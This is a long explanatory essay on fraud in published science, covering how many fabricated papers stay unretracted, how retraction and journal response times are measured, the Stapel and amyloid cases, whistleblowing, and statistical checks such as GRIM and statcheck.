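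The same survey result can go with very different shares of fake papers. Suppose 1,000 researchers each put their name to 20 papers, with four authors on every paper, so that together they produce 5,000 papers. If 2 percent of them cheat, there are 20 cheats. Assuming no two cheats work on the same fake paper, 20 papers are fake (0.4 percent) if each cheat fakes one, and 200 are fake (4 percent) if each fakes ten.

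The share of retracted papers needs adjusting too, because many retractions have nothing to do with fraud. Anikin (2025) notes in *Can I trust this paper?* that estimates of the share involving fraud range from 20 to 94 percent. If 0.12 percent of all papers are retracted, then between 0.024 and 0.113 percent are retracted for fraud. If between 0.4 and 4 percent of all papers are fabricated, journals would have retracted between 0.6 percent (0.024 / 4) and 28 percent (0.113 / 0.4) of the fabricated ones. About 70 to 99 percent of fabricated papers would remain unretracted.

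Even this wide range depends on the assumptions. If each researcher wrote 100 papers and each cheat faked only one, fakes would make up 0.08 percent of the literature, which is less than the share that journals retract. The Norwegian figure would also be consistent with a high catch rate. Fanelli argues against assuming one fake per cheat, though, because people found guilty of misconduct have usually committed it more than once. Steen and colleagues found that 409 of the 2,047 retracted papers they studied were written by authors with more than five retractions each.

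Evidence from the papers themselves does not require the conversion, and it also suggests that retraction records miss many cases. Fanelli cites a check by the *Journal of Cell Biology* that found improperly manipulated images in eight of 800 submitted papers. If 1 percent of the papers published by journals without such a check also contain improperly manipulated images, that problem alone affects about eight times as many papers as journals retract for all reasons.

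By March 2021, the image specialist Elisabeth Bik and others had publicly listed more than 1,300 papers that they suspected came from paper mills. Journals had retracted 370 of them, or about 28 percent, according to *Unveiling scientific articles from paper mills with provenance analysis*. The other 930 or so had been flagged but were still waiting for a decision or had been passed over.

*Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* reports more than 400,000 suspected paper-mill papers over 20 years. The ten publishers that Oppenlaender studied had retracted 46,087 papers for any reason since 1997, at most 12 percent of that number. Some of the suspected papers are surely genuine, and other publishers have also retracted papers, but adjusting for either is unlikely to close the gap.

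The share of journal submissions that come from paper mills is a poor guide to the mills' share of the published literature as a whole, because mills target particular journals and editors reject many of the manuscripts. *How to fight fake papers* reports that two journals traced roughly 5 to 10 percent of their submissions to mills, and that the rate at some journals reached 46 percent.

*Retraction data are still useless*, a 2026 blog post, puts the unreliable share of the unretracted literature at 40 to more than 80 percent. That share can include honest studies that were too small or badly analysed, so it doesn't measure misconduct.

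It seems safe to say that journals have not retracted most fabricated papers. The unretracted share is plausibly between 70 and 99 percent, but the evidence doesn't support a more exact estimate. It also doesn't show how many of these papers have gone unnoticed and how many were noticed without any result.

### Has retraction become faster?

Steen and colleagues found that papers published in 2002 or earlier had stood for an average of 49.8 months before retraction, compared with 23.8 months for later papers, which looks like a striking improvement. Palmer's *Retractions Occurring More Quickly* quotes Fanelli calling this "very good news." *A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* (2016) likewise concluded from 2,659 retracted articles that science was responding faster than ever.

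Steen and colleagues were more careful, warning that many recent papers might still be retracted, which would raise the later average time to retraction. They searched PubMed in May 2012, so a paper from 2010 could have gone unretracted for little more than two years, and one from 1980 for more than thirty.

When they grouped the same papers by the year of retraction, the trend reversed.

| How the papers are grouped | Earlier group | Later group |
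|---|---|---|
| By publication: up to 2002, then after 2002 | 49.8 months | 23.8 months |
| By retraction: 1973–2002, then 2003–2012 | 29.6 months | 33.8 months |

The constant-rate example shows how the first row could arise without any change in detection speed. With a mean detection time of 10 years, papers followed for 20 years have a median delay of 5.7 years among those caught. Papers followed for five years have a median of 2.2 years. Someone comparing the two groups would conclude that detection had become more than twice as fast, even though the rate was the same.

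Cancer research shows much the same pattern. In *Retractions in cancer research*, the average lag was 7.3 years for papers from 1995 to 2004 and 2.3 years for papers from 2005 to 2014. The search took place around 2015, when the older papers had been in print for about 15 years on average and the newer ones for about five and a half. If detection is slow and steady, retractions are spread almost evenly over the time since publication, and the average lag is a little under half of that time, as it was for both groups.

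#### Old papers, late retractions

The rise in the second row of the table has a different cause, which is that journals retracted a backlog of old papers. This raises the average lag for that year, just as reopening old cases can make a publisher look slow, and a single fraud inquiry can produce such a backlog. In 2011, journals retracted 69 papers by the German anaesthetist Joachim Boldt and his associates, an average of 79.7 months after publication, and 28 by the virologist Naoki Mori and his associates, after an average of 56.4 months.

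Those two groups accounted for 97 of the year's 374 retractions, and their papers had stood for an average of 73 months. If the other 277 papers had stood for an average of 28 months, as papers by authors with five or fewer retractions did, the average for the whole year would be almost 40 months. Retracting the two groups' papers would have raised the average by about a year, even though removing old fakes is an improvement.

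Grouping papers by year of retraction also distorts the average delay in another way. Charniga and colleagues explain that in a growing epidemic, most people who fall ill today were infected recently, because recent infections are more numerous. This makes delays look short when researchers start from the illness and count backwards. The scientific literature has also been growing, so a given year's retractions include many new papers. This growth lowers the average delay, while archive clean-ups raise it.

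#### Signs of a real change

Venturini and colleagues found a median lag of about 21 years for retracted papers from 1992, compared with about two years for those from the last decade of their study. They take this as a sign of faster detection. Most of the difference is unavoidable, because their data end in 2025 and a paper from 2021 can't have a lag of 21 years. Some of the apparent improvement may still be real.

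But unequal follow-up can't explain the 21-year median for papers from 1992. Those papers had been available for 33 years, so if journals had retracted them at a constant rate, the median delay among the retracted ones would be below 16.5 years. Journals therefore retracted these papers more often when they were old than when they were new. Indian papers from the 1990s have a similar history. They took about 15 years on average to be retracted, and most of the retractions came after 2007, according to *Two Decades of Scientific Misconduct in India* (2024).

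The most likely reason is that journals have become more willing to retract. Fanelli pointed out in *Why Growing Retractions Are (Mostly) a Good Sign* (2013) that many more journals were issuing retractions than before, while the number per retracting journal had not grown. If that willingness applies to new papers as well as old ones, a bad paper published today should be retracted sooner than one published in 1992, though not necessarily if the late retractions came mainly from a few large clean-ups.

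Studies of single fields don't settle whether retractions are getting faster. *Temporal Trends, Characteristics, and Citations of Retracted Articles in Cardiovascular Medicine* found that newer papers were retracted sooner, even after the researchers excluded the author with the most retractions. Excluding that author accounts for one large clean-up but not for the shorter follow-up of newer papers. In rheumatology, Vettori and Iudici found no significant change.

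Steen and colleagues also tested whether closer attention from readers speeds up retraction. As a rough measure of attention, they used a journal's impact factor, which reflects how often researchers cite its articles. Fraudulent papers in high-impact journals were retracted sooner, but impact factor explained only about 1 percent of the variation in time to retraction. Since every paper in the sample had been retracted, the test couldn't show whether attention makes a fraud more likely to be caught at all.

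### What a sound estimate would need

Steen and colleagues tried to correct for the missing cases by predicting future retractions. From past lags, they calculated that 68.41 percent of papers that deserve retraction are retracted within three years. Journals had retracted 151 papers from 2010, so they predicted an eventual total of 221 (151 ÷ 0.6841).

The model's weak point is its assumption that journals find and retract every such paper within 200 months, or 16.7 years. The researchers' own data included a lag of 304 months, and one of Fujii's papers from 1994 stood for about 18 years. More importantly, the model leaves out papers that are never caught, so the 68 percent is a share of the papers that journals eventually retract, not of all bad papers.

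The corrections that epidemiologists use have a similar limit. They can estimate the long delays missing from recent data only if the event eventually happens. That condition holds in a study of incubation periods, where everyone eventually develops symptoms, but a fabricated paper may never be retracted.

A better estimate would start with a random sample of published papers, chosen without regard to complaints. Investigators would examine the raw data behind each one and identify as many failures as they could, including those that nobody had reported. Carlisle's audits of medical trials go some way in this direction. With both the caught and the uncaught failures in hand, the calculation for a constant rate is simple:

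detection rate = failures caught ÷ total years that all the failures stood undetected

In the example of 1,000 papers, the 393 caught papers had stood for a total of about 900 years before detection, and the 607 uncaught papers had stood for about 3,035. Dividing 393 detections by all 3,935 years gives a rate of 0.1 per year and the correct mean delay of 10 years. Without the uncaught papers, dividing 393 by 900 gives a rate of 0.44 per year and a mean delay of only 2.3 years.

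To find out whether detection has become faster, researchers would have to compare papers from different years, following each group for the same length of time. Even then, a rise in the share of papers retracted within five years could mean either that journals have become quicker or that there are more bad papers to find. To measure detection latency rather than retraction lag, researchers would also need the date of the first concern about each paper, which the databases lack.

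## How long journals take to act on a report

Retraction databases do not record when someone complained about a paper, but the people who complained know the date. Several groups of researchers have reported suspect papers in bulk, kept their emails and counted how many cases the journals closed. Their records separate the time a journal took to respond from the time before anyone complained.

### 891 suspect papers in women's health

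*Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* (Shivantha, Au and colleagues, 2025) follows 891 papers the researchers had reported to 206 journals between November 2017 and April 2024. The team's senior member was Ben Mol, an obstetrician at Monash University in Australia. The researchers came across the first papers while preparing reviews and medical guidelines, then checked other work by the same authors.

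The team assessed the papers with a checklist covering seven areas, including a trial's timeframe, its drop-out rate and the make-up of its patient groups. They reported a paper if it raised concerns in several areas, or if a single finding strongly suggested that the data were not genuine. They sent each editor a detailed email asking for an investigation under COPE's guidelines, and wrote again if nobody replied or if six months passed without news.

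By the end of April 2024, the journals had decided 263 cases, or 30 percent. They retracted 152 papers, issued expressions of concern about 75, corrected six and took no action on 30. Only 13 percent of the reported papers received a decision within a year, and the estimated median wait was 38 months. About three-quarters of the journals had not decided any cases.

In 86 percent of the decisions, the journal issued a retraction or an expression of concern, which suggests that most of the complaints were sound. The undecided complaints could be weaker if editors settle the clearest cases first. Shivantha and colleagues doubt this because some of the simplest cases were still open. They list six in which they think an expression of concern should have taken no more than two weeks.

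One team sent all the complaints, and three-quarters of the papers came from Egypt, so the 38-month figure may not apply to other fields or to complaints from less persistent readers.

### How to estimate a wait that isn't over

The journals had decided fewer than a third of the cases, so the researchers had to estimate the median wait, which is the time by which half of the cases have a decision. They used the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each open case as undecided for as long as it was observed.

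Suppose someone sends 50 complaints in January of one year and 50 more the following January, and counts the results at the end of the second year. Ten of the 100 complaints lead to a decision within a year of being sent, five from each batch. That leaves 90 percent open after one year. Only the first batch has been waiting longer than that, with 45 cases still open. If journals decide nine of those 45 in their second year, 80 percent of them stay open. The estimated share still open after two years is therefore 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent. In general:

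share still open = (1 − *d*<sub>1</sub>/*n*<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − *d*<sub>2</sub>/*n*<sub>2</sub>) × …

Here *n* is the number of open cases under observation at the start of each period and *d* is the number decided during it. The median is the point at which the share falls to 50 percent.

As with retractions, counting only the finished cases would make the wait look short, since ten of the 19 decisions came within a year.

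This probably explains a difference between two versions of the study. An earlier preprint, *Publishers' Post-Publication Response on Concerns Regarding False Data in Clinical Research* (Shivantha, Au and colleagues, 2024), had the same 891 papers and 263 decisions but gave a median of 16 months. Thirteen percent of 891 is about 116 papers, so roughly 44 percent of the 263 decisions came within a year. The halfway point must then have come soon after the first year, which fits a median of 16 months for decided cases but not one of 38 months.

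The figures for individual journals also rose. *Post-Publication Response on Concerns raised Regarding False Data in clinical research*, a set of 2024 conference slides by Shivantha, Au and colleagues, gives a median of 11 months for the 57 papers reported to *Fertility and Sterility*. The published article gives 31 months for the same number of papers. The article's abstract describes the overall figure of 38 months as the median for papers with a decision, but according to the methods section, the estimate also includes open cases.

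Grouping the complaints by the year of the first email gives a rough check on the 38 months.

| First email | Papers | Months waited by April 2024 | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 19 | 52–64 | 95% |
| 2020 | 62 | 40–52 | 74% |
| 2021 | 187 | 28–40 | 49% |
| 2022 | 351 | 16–28 | 22% |
| 2023 | 199 | 4–16 | 14% |

Journals had decided almost exactly half of the 2021 complaints after about three years, so a median of 38 months is believable. The method assumes that journals will handle newer complaints as quickly as older ones. If the growing number of complaints has overloaded the journals, newer complaints will take longer.

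### Ten years of duplicated images

A survey of scientific images has a longer follow-up. For *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (2016), Elisabeth Bik examined only the images in 20,621 papers from 40 journals, spending about one minute on each paper. All the papers contained the term "Western blot", the name of a laboratory test that shows proteins as dark bands. Her co-authors, Casadevall and Fang, helped confirm what she found.

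They found 782 papers, or 3.8 percent, that used the same image for different experiments. Of these, 230 contained an unchanged copy, which can happen by accident. Another 356 contained a copy that had been shifted, rotated or flipped, and 196 contained an image that had itself been altered, for example by duplicating single bands. Such changes take some effort, so misconduct is more likely in those papers.

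Bik reported all 782 papers to the journals in 2014 and 2015. She wrote in Science Chronicle (2019) that most journals acknowledged her report and then sent nothing more. According to her slides, *How I started my science integrity career*, journals had corrected or retracted 35 percent of the papers by 2020 and 59 percent by 2025. She gave a slightly later count in Retraction Watch's *10 years ago, Elisabeth Bik published a preprint heard around the world* (2026).

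| Status of the 782 papers | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Retracted | 44 | 177 |
| Expression of concern | 2 | 42 |
| Corrected | 196 | 256 |
| No notice | 540 | 307 |

Three-quarters of the retractions came after the 2019 count, more than three years after Bik's reports. In 2024, one journal retracted a paper that she had reported in 2015. The evidence in these cases was visible in the published papers from the start, so the time needed to find it doesn't explain a nine-year delay.

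The halfway point fell between five and ten years after the reports, later than in Mol's cohort. But Shivantha and colleagues counted a private decision to take no action as an outcome, while Bik could count only public notices. Journals may have investigated some of her 307 remaining papers and found nothing worth correcting.

Journals don't seem to respond much better to newer complaints about images. Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues (2025), in *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*, checked 608 papers on a type of bleeding around the brain and judged 243 of them problematic. They began posting their findings in August 2023. By July 2025, journals had corrected 55 of the 243 papers, retracted 19 and attached expressions of concern to seven. Some of those notices were unrelated to the team's reports.

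Their results also show why speed alone is a poor target. Nine of the 55 corrected papers still had image problems. In Retraction Watch's *Widespread image reuse, manipulation uncovered in animal studies of brain injury* (2025), Kimberley Wever, one of the researchers, described three papers that shared an image, of which one could be retracted, one corrected and one left alone.

### Replies without decisions

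A journal can reply quickly to an email about a paper and still do nothing about the paper. *A randomised investigation of journal responses to academic and journalist enquiry* (Bolland, Avenell and colleagues, 2018) tested whether journals respond differently to academics and journalists. The researchers had raised concerns about 33 clinical trials from one Japanese group. Journals had retracted ten, and the other 23 were in 12 journals, whose editors had known of the concerns for months.

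The team randomly assigned six journals to receive a letter from the academics and six to receive one from Stephen Buranyi, a journalist who had written about research fraud for the *Guardian*. Each journal got up to three emails, three weeks apart. Ten of the 12 replied, a median of 21 days after the first email.

That figure mostly reflects when the reminders went out. Three journals answered the first email, and five answered the second, which went out three weeks later. Eight of the ten replies arrived within a day of the most recent email, so editors could apparently answer quickly, but most replied only after a second or third email.

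The journalist did not get faster replies than the academics, but with six journals in each group, the test could have detected only a very large difference. The content of the replies differed a little more. Two assessors who did not know which letter each journal had received rated five of the six replies to the academics as of limited use and one as useless. None of the journalist's enquiries produced useful information, and two went unanswered.

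Three journals said they would follow up, but none did within five months. In that time, one of the 23 trials was retracted, and readers received no public warning about the other 22. The time to an acknowledgement is therefore a poor measure of how long journals take to act.

### Why cases stall

Part of the delay comes from passing the case to the author's employer. COPE's *Cooperation between research institutions and journals on research integrity* (2024) advises editors to ask the suspected authors for an explanation first, then ask the employer to investigate if the answer is unsatisfactory. The editor may hear little during the investigation, since some countries forbid an institution even to confirm that one exists.

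Investigations by the US Office of Research Integrity took 20 months on average between 2001 and 2010, and some took at least nine years, according to Bolland and colleagues. If an editor waits for the verdict before acting, the paper stands until the investigation ends.

The employer also has a conflict of interest, because a finding of misconduct can damage its reputation. *Ten Years later* (2023) offers some evidence that this conflict matters. It follows 300 papers by a research group with known misconduct, 292 of which the study's researchers had reported to publishers and universities between 2013 and early 2020. By April 2023, no publisher or university had assessed 91 of the 300 papers.

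Publishers and universities often disagreed about the papers that both had assessed. Universities had decided that 84 of these needed no editorial action, but publishers retracted 58 of them. The universities may have been protecting themselves, or they may have been asking whether their employee was guilty, whereas editors have to ask whether the paper is reliable.

Journals have their own conflicts of interest, because retracting a paper means admitting they published bad work, and a disputed retraction can lead to a lawsuit. COPE advises caution in sanctioning authors because sanctions could bring legal challenges over lost earnings or damaged reputations. Complainants also face legal threats. A prominent obstetrician whose data Mol had questioned threatened to sue him, according to Retraction Watch's *High-profile ob-gyn accused of duplicating data threatens to sue critic* (2024).

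It is hard to measure how much these motives slow a case, but the differences between journals suggest that their own choices affect the delay. In Mol's cohort, the *European Journal of Contraception & Reproductive Health Care* decided 19 of 24 cases, with a median wait of 22 months, and retracted 18 papers. *Contraception*, a journal in the same specialty, decided none of its 11 cases. Among publishers, the median was seven months at Karger and 42 at Elsevier. Karger had only nine cases, and the papers varied in difficulty, but it seems unlikely that authors sent all their hard cases to particular journals.

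Some editors also seem unsure how to investigate. *Experience With Communications to Medical Journals Requesting Investigation Into Published Articles*, by Mol, Thornton and Li, describes an earlier stage of the same campaign. One journal had access to the original data but relied on an expert the author had chosen. Five editors shared data with the complainants, who found signs of possible fabrication, mostly repeated strings of numbers, in 14 of the 18 data sets. Requests for data can therefore settle some cases if somebody examines the data, though editors have limited time for such work.

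Finally, journals have no binding deadline for making a decision. In *Scientific Misconduct*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, tells editors to start the appropriate procedures but sets no time limit. In 2023, a British House of Commons committee recommended that publishers respond within two months, but Shivantha and colleagues say publishers are not doing so. By contrast, some laws set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents.

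A deadline could help most after the editor has decided what to do. Mol and colleagues found six papers that journals had agreed to retract but had not retracted nine months later, although no investigation was left to finish.

### Fairness to authors

Publishers have reason to move carefully, since a retraction can end a career and a complaint may be mistaken. Aquarius and colleagues initially marked 250 papers as suspicious but cleared seven after hearing from editors or authors, or looking more closely. In Mol's cohort, 30 of the 263 decisions were to take no action. Those 30 papers may not all be sound, but an editor who retracted every reported paper would harm some innocent researchers.

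People can also use complaints to retaliate. About 50 of Mol's own papers have been investigated since 2020, usually after anonymous complaints, he told Retraction Watch (*Sleuth loses paper for duplicate publication after flagging hundreds of untrustworthy articles*, 2025). He has two retractions, one for duplicate publication and one that he and his colleagues requested after finding an error. An editor who receives an anonymous accusation can't tell from the email alone whether the sender is a careful reader or someone retaliating.

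According to Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*, COPE's 2025 guidelines require clear evidence that the findings are unreliable or that misconduct occurred before a paper is retracted, so the burden of proof rests on those who want it withdrawn. When concerns are credible but the evidence is inconclusive, the guidelines call for an expression of concern. The journal *Stroke* put expressions of concern on papers while it waited for the results of Loma Linda University's review of them. Its publisher, the American Heart Association, told Retraction Watch that its editors balance timely responses against "the need for thorough, detailed work".

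The 2025 guidelines are meant to keep journals from delaying action indefinitely for the sake of fairness. They list circumstances that should not hold up a retraction, including uncooperative authors, a slow institution and an unfinished institutional investigation. If resolving a credible concern will take several months, the journal should publish an expression of concern in the meantime.

In The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Guidance from COPE* (2026), COPE's executive officer, Natalie Ridgway, explained that editors judge whether a paper is credible, while institutions judge the authors' intent and culpability. The older practice tended to treat these questions as one. Separating them lets an editor who is confident that a paper is unreliable retract it before anyone has established who was at fault.

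COPE still sets no deadline in days or months. Its chair, Nancy Chescheir, told Retraction Watch that the time needed to reach a decision varies too widely to set one. Andrew Grey, a researcher in New Zealand whose complaints have led to many retractions, called the timing "too vague" and argued that a journal should publish a retraction within a few weeks of deciding on it. Chescheir's objection doesn't really apply to his proposal, because editors could still take as long as they need to weigh the evidence.

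Fairness to authors is also a weaker argument against early warnings than against early retractions. An expression of concern can hurt an author's reputation, but the journal can lift it if the paper turns out to be sound. Harm to a patient treated on the basis of false data may be harder to undo. However, COPE can't compel journals to issue these warnings quickly. It introduced a stricter code of conduct for its members in 2026, but Ridgway stressed that COPE is not a regulator. Mol's cohort ends in April 2024, so it can't show whether the new guidance has shortened the wait.

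### After the retraction

A retraction does little good if people go on using the paper. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this last stage on English-language Wikipedia. They found 833 retracted papers cited on 900 pages, making 1,181 paper-page pairs. They then searched the pages' edit histories to see when each citation appeared and whether anyone had dealt with it.

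In 28 percent of the pairs, the page mentioned the retraction from the start. The other 845 citations were misleading. Editors added 608 of them before the cited paper was retracted and 237 afterwards without a warning in the text. A third of the 845 were still uncorrected in October 2024.

The researchers also used the Kaplan–Meier method, after leaving out 83 citations that editors had fixed before the retraction. The median time to a correction was 1,344 days, or 3.7 years, counted from when a paper was both retracted and cited on the page. A paper that took the median time in Mol's cohort to be retracted and then the median time to be corrected on Wikipedia would mislead readers for almost seven years after the first complaint.

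The median wait was 228 days in the physical sciences but 1,846 days, about five years, in the health sciences. Journals corrected citations to open-access papers sooner, but took longer to correct citations to frequently cited papers. Shi and colleagues suggest that editors may hesitate to challenge a source that looks authoritative.

These figures somewhat overstate how long readers went without a warning. The researchers counted a citation as corrected only if an editor removed it or put a warning in the main text. But a program called RetractionBot marks retracted papers in the reference list, where readers could have seen its note much earlier. Editors also corrected citations faster after the bot had marked them. The bot may have drawn their attention to the problem, but the study was observational, so there could be other explanations.

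Scientists also overlook notices. In a study of 172 clinical trial papers by one nutrition researcher, Studd and colleagues found that retractions and other warnings did not reduce citations, Retraction Watch reported in 2026. The result may not hold for papers by other researchers.

The error can reach patients through medical guidelines. Shivantha and colleagues describe guidance on a balloon device used to lift the baby's head during caesarean births. The guidance was based on an analysis dominated by a single trial, and it was revised only after that trial was retracted, five years after the first concerns. A Cochrane review once cited dozens of Fujii's papers. Cochrane now routinely checks its more than 9,500 reviews for retracted studies, and has already found dozens of reviews that include them.

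## Who notices: insiders, readers and systematic checks

Mol, Bik and Aquarius all complained about papers as readers with no connection to the authors. Outside checkers like them have become more common, but most of the well-known frauds came to light because someone close to the research spoke up. Journals and a few researchers have also begun to check papers that nobody has complained about.

### How 40 frauds came to light

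In *Scientific Misconduct and the Myth of Self-Correction in Science* (2012), the psychologists Wolfgang Stroebe, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears collected about 40 known cases of fraud and looked at how each was discovered. They wanted to test the common belief that science corrects itself through peer review before publication and failed replications afterwards. They found that whistleblowers with inside information exposed most of the frauds, and that peer review and failed replications exposed few.

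The 40 cases are a convenience sample, made up of cases the researchers could easily find. This favours big scandals that led to a published inquiry, and inquiries often begin with an insider's complaint. A paper that a journal quietly retracts after a reader's email leaves much less of a public record. The categories also overlap, since a student may become a whistleblower after failing to repeat a supervisor's result. Like the retraction databases, the sample contains only frauds that somebody caught.

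It also predates much of the work by outside checkers. Kennedy (2024), in *Addressing researcher fraud*, agrees that people close to the research have been the most common source of allegations, but notes that more now come from people who had no part in it. Insiders may therefore uncover a smaller share of cases today than they did in 2012.

Peer reviewers catch few frauds partly because they aren't looking for them. As Stroebe and his colleagues put it, "Scientists do not expect their colleagues to falsify their data". Reviewers check whether the conclusions follow from the results, and a competent fabricator invents results that support the conclusions.

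Failed replications are weak evidence of fraud because they have many innocent explanations. The second laboratory may have used different materials or too few subjects, or the first result may have been a fluke. Researchers who can't repeat a famous experiment often suspect their own technique and move on without publishing. A fabricated result can even replicate if the fabricator correctly guessed what a real experiment would show.

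### Diederik Stapel

Diederik Stapel was a prominent Dutch social psychologist and a dean at Tilburg University. He would design a study in detail with a student or colleague, then offer to run it himself at schools where he claimed to have special arrangements. He never ran the experiments, but made up the data and handed them over for analysis, according to *Dutch 'Lord of the Data' Forged Dozens of Studies* (2011), an article in Science.

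Stapel's earliest publication with confirmed fraud dates from 2004, though investigators strongly suspected fraud in papers from as early as 1996, according to *Levelt* (2012), a report in Tilburg's university newspaper, Univers. In the spring of 2010, a graduate student noticed anomalies in three experiments Stapel had supposedly run for him and asked for the raw data, according to a New York Times Magazine account quoted in Scientific American's *Reluctance to act on suspicions about fellow scientists*.

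In late August 2011, three young researchers took their evidence against Stapel to the department head, Marcel Zeelenberg. Tilburg had suspended Stapel by early September, Scientific American reported. Some of the evidence was crude. *Tools of the data detective* (Crone and Green, 2025) reports that the data sets contained large numbers of duplicated rows.

In a 2013 letter to The Psychologist, Levelt and the other two chairs of the committees that investigated the Stapel case described how many people had missed the fraud. Seventy co-authors, the reviewers of leading journals and 18 committees that examined Stapel's doctoral students had handled his 137 publications, and none had suspected fraud. Fifty-five of the publications were fraudulent, and the investigating committees found serious evidence of fraud in another ten.

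The committees found that at least two earlier groups of whistleblowers had raised questions about Stapel's work, and that no one had followed up. Colleagues who failed to replicate his findings tended to blame themselves. When people asked to see raw data, Stapel made excuses or threatened them.

### The 2006 amyloid paper

In March 2006, Nature published a paper on Alzheimer's disease by Sylvain Lesné, Karen Ashe and colleagues at the University of Minnesota. It described a form of the protein amyloid beta that seemed to impair memory in rats. The finding supported the leading theory of the disease, and about 2,300 papers had cited it by 2022.

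Matthew Schrag, a neuroscientist at Vanderbilt University, came to the 2006 paper by accident. In 2021 a lawyer hired him to examine another group's research behind an experimental Alzheimer's drug. The lawyer's clients were betting that the drug maker's share price would fall. While searching PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers, Schrag saw questions about other work by Lesné. He then found signs of manipulation in the 2006 paper's images, including bands that appeared to be copied.

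Schrag sent his concerns to the US National Institutes of Health in January 2022. Four months later, one of its institutes awarded Lesné a new grant. In July 2022, Science published an investigation by the journalist Charles Piller, and Nature warned readers that it was looking into the figures. Nature retracted the paper in June 2024. Ashe agreed to the retraction but maintained that the altered images did not change the paper's conclusions. Lesné disagreed with the retraction.

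| | Stapel | Amyloid paper |
|---|---|---|
| Failure enters use | 2004 (earliest confirmed) | March 2006 |
| Someone notices | by spring 2010 | late 2021 |
| Report that led to action | August 2011 | January 2022 |
| First major decision | suspension, September 2011 | retraction, June 2024 |
| Detection latency | about 6 years | almost 16 years |
| Response latency | days or weeks | about 2½ years |

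The response times are not fully comparable, because a university can suspend an employee long before a journal is ready to retract a paper. Stapel also admitted falsifying data soon after the university confronted him. The response in his case would look slower if it were timed from the first group of whistleblowers.

Still, the two cases show why insiders are valuable. Stapel's students had the data files and knew he claimed to have collected data at schools, which they could have contacted. Schrag, working only from published images, could show that bands looked copied, but without the original films and notebooks he couldn't establish who had changed the bands or what the unaltered results would have been.

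Outside checkers have other advantages. They don't depend on the author for a job or a reference, and they can compare papers from several institutions, as Kranke and his colleagues did with Fujii's trials. But nobody assigns them papers to check. Any reader of Nature could have seen the copied bands from 2006 on, and Schrag found them because an unrelated job had led him to Lesné's work.

Some outsiders get further by asking for data. Crone and Green describe how Uri Simonsohn, a behavioural scientist, noticed that results by the Dutch psychologist Dirk Smeesters matched his hypotheses too closely. Simonsohn's simulations showed that real sampling was very unlikely to produce such data, and he contacted Smeesters. The university then investigated. Smeesters admitted leaving out data to get significant results, said that the raw data had been lost when a home computer failed, and resigned.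 As in Fujii's case, the published numbers were enough to justify an inquiry, but the employer had to carry it out.

### What it costs to report

The people best placed to see fabrication often find it hardest to report safely. A doctoral student depends on a supervisor for funding, references and authorship, and if the supervisor's data are false, the student's thesis may be worthless. Ten of the dissertations Stapel supervised were at least partly fraudulent, although the students had not taken part in the fraud.

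*On the Willingness to Report and the Consequences of Reporting Research Misconduct* (Horbach, Breit and colleagues, 2020) surveyed staff at eight European universities in 2017 and analysed 194 accounts of misconduct that respondents had seen or heard about. Among researchers with permanent jobs, 59 percent said the case had been reported, compared with only 31 percent of those on temporary contracts. The figure was 67 percent for professors and 39 percent for doctoral students and teaching assistants. Many of the junior researchers who kept quiet feared for their careers, expected management to do nothing, or did not know where to complain.

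More serious offences were also reported more often. Witnesses said 11 of 13 fabrication cases had been reported, compared with 16 of 49 authorship disputes. The sample was small and made up of volunteers, so these proportions can't be applied to universities in general.

Fear of reprisals was more common in these accounts than reprisals themselves. Only 7 percent of permanent staff and no temporary staff described a negative outcome. Many more, 55 percent of temporary and 38 percent of permanent staff, said that nothing happened. But people who expect to suffer for reporting often stay silent, and a survey of current employees misses most of those who have left, so the real risk of reprisal may be higher.

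An older survey points that way. In 1995 the Research Triangle Institute, working for the US Office of Research Integrity, surveyed people who had reported misconduct in health research. More than two-thirds said they had suffered at least one negative consequence, such as pressure to drop the allegation or the loss of a job. Their cases were formal ones, where the stakes were probably higher than in many of the incidents Horbach and colleagues collected.

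Outside checkers risk being sued. After Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson published evidence of altered data in studies by Francesca Gino, a professor at Harvard Business School, she sued them and Harvard in 2023 for more than $25 million. She denied misconduct. A judge dismissed the defamation claims in September 2024, but defending such a case is expensive even for the winner. By the time Kennedy wrote, supporters had raised more than $380,000 for the three researchers' legal costs.

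Protecting whistleblowers can conflict with fairness to the accused. Under the US rules that Kennedy describes, investigators interview the complainant, but the accused researcher has no right to cross-examine that person. This makes retaliation harder but also makes a false or malicious complaint harder to challenge. Employees of AI companies who report problems face many of the same risks, under different laws.

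### Checking every paper's numbers

An editor can run the same systematic check on every manuscript, without anyone needing to be suspicious or brave. If the check works, the journal can stop a false paper before anyone relies on it.

The simplest statistical checks use arithmetic. The GRIM test, which Nick Brown and James Heathers published in 2016, applies to averages of whole numbers, such as answers on a scale from one to seven. If 25 people answer, their total must be a whole number, so the average must be a multiple of 1/25, or 0.04. The average could therefore be 3.44 or 3.48, but not 3.47.

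With 25 people, an average can have only 25 of the 100 two-decimal endings. Someone who invents an average without doing the arithmetic has about a 75 percent chance of choosing an impossible one, and three invented averages would all pass about once in 64 attempts. The test gets weaker as the sample grows, and at 100 people it can't detect anything because every two-decimal ending is possible.

Brown and Heathers found 71 psychology papers that they could check with the GRIM test, and 36 of them contained at least one impossible average. They requested the data for 21 papers and received nine data sets, all of which confirmed an error. Three of the nine papers needed extensive corrections. Failing the test is good evidence of a mistake, but most of the errors were probably honest slips, so it is poor evidence of fraud.

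Another program, statcheck, looks for inconsistent significance tests. Psychology papers usually report a test statistic, its degrees of freedom and a *p*-value, and the first two determine the third. The program extracts all three from the text, recalculates the *p*-value and flags any mismatch. In a study of eight psychology journals, Michèle Nuijten and colleagues (2016) found a mismatch in about half of the papers. In one paper in eight, the mismatch could have changed whether a result counted as statistically significant. A later validation by Nuijten's team found that the program mistakenly flags between 0 and 4 percent of consistent results, depending on the settings. It flags a far higher share of honest researchers, because honest mistakes also produce mismatches.

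Other tests need the raw data. Benford's law describes how often each digit comes first in many natural collections of numbers:

share of numbers that begin with digit *a* = log<sub>10</sub>((*a* + 1)/*a*)

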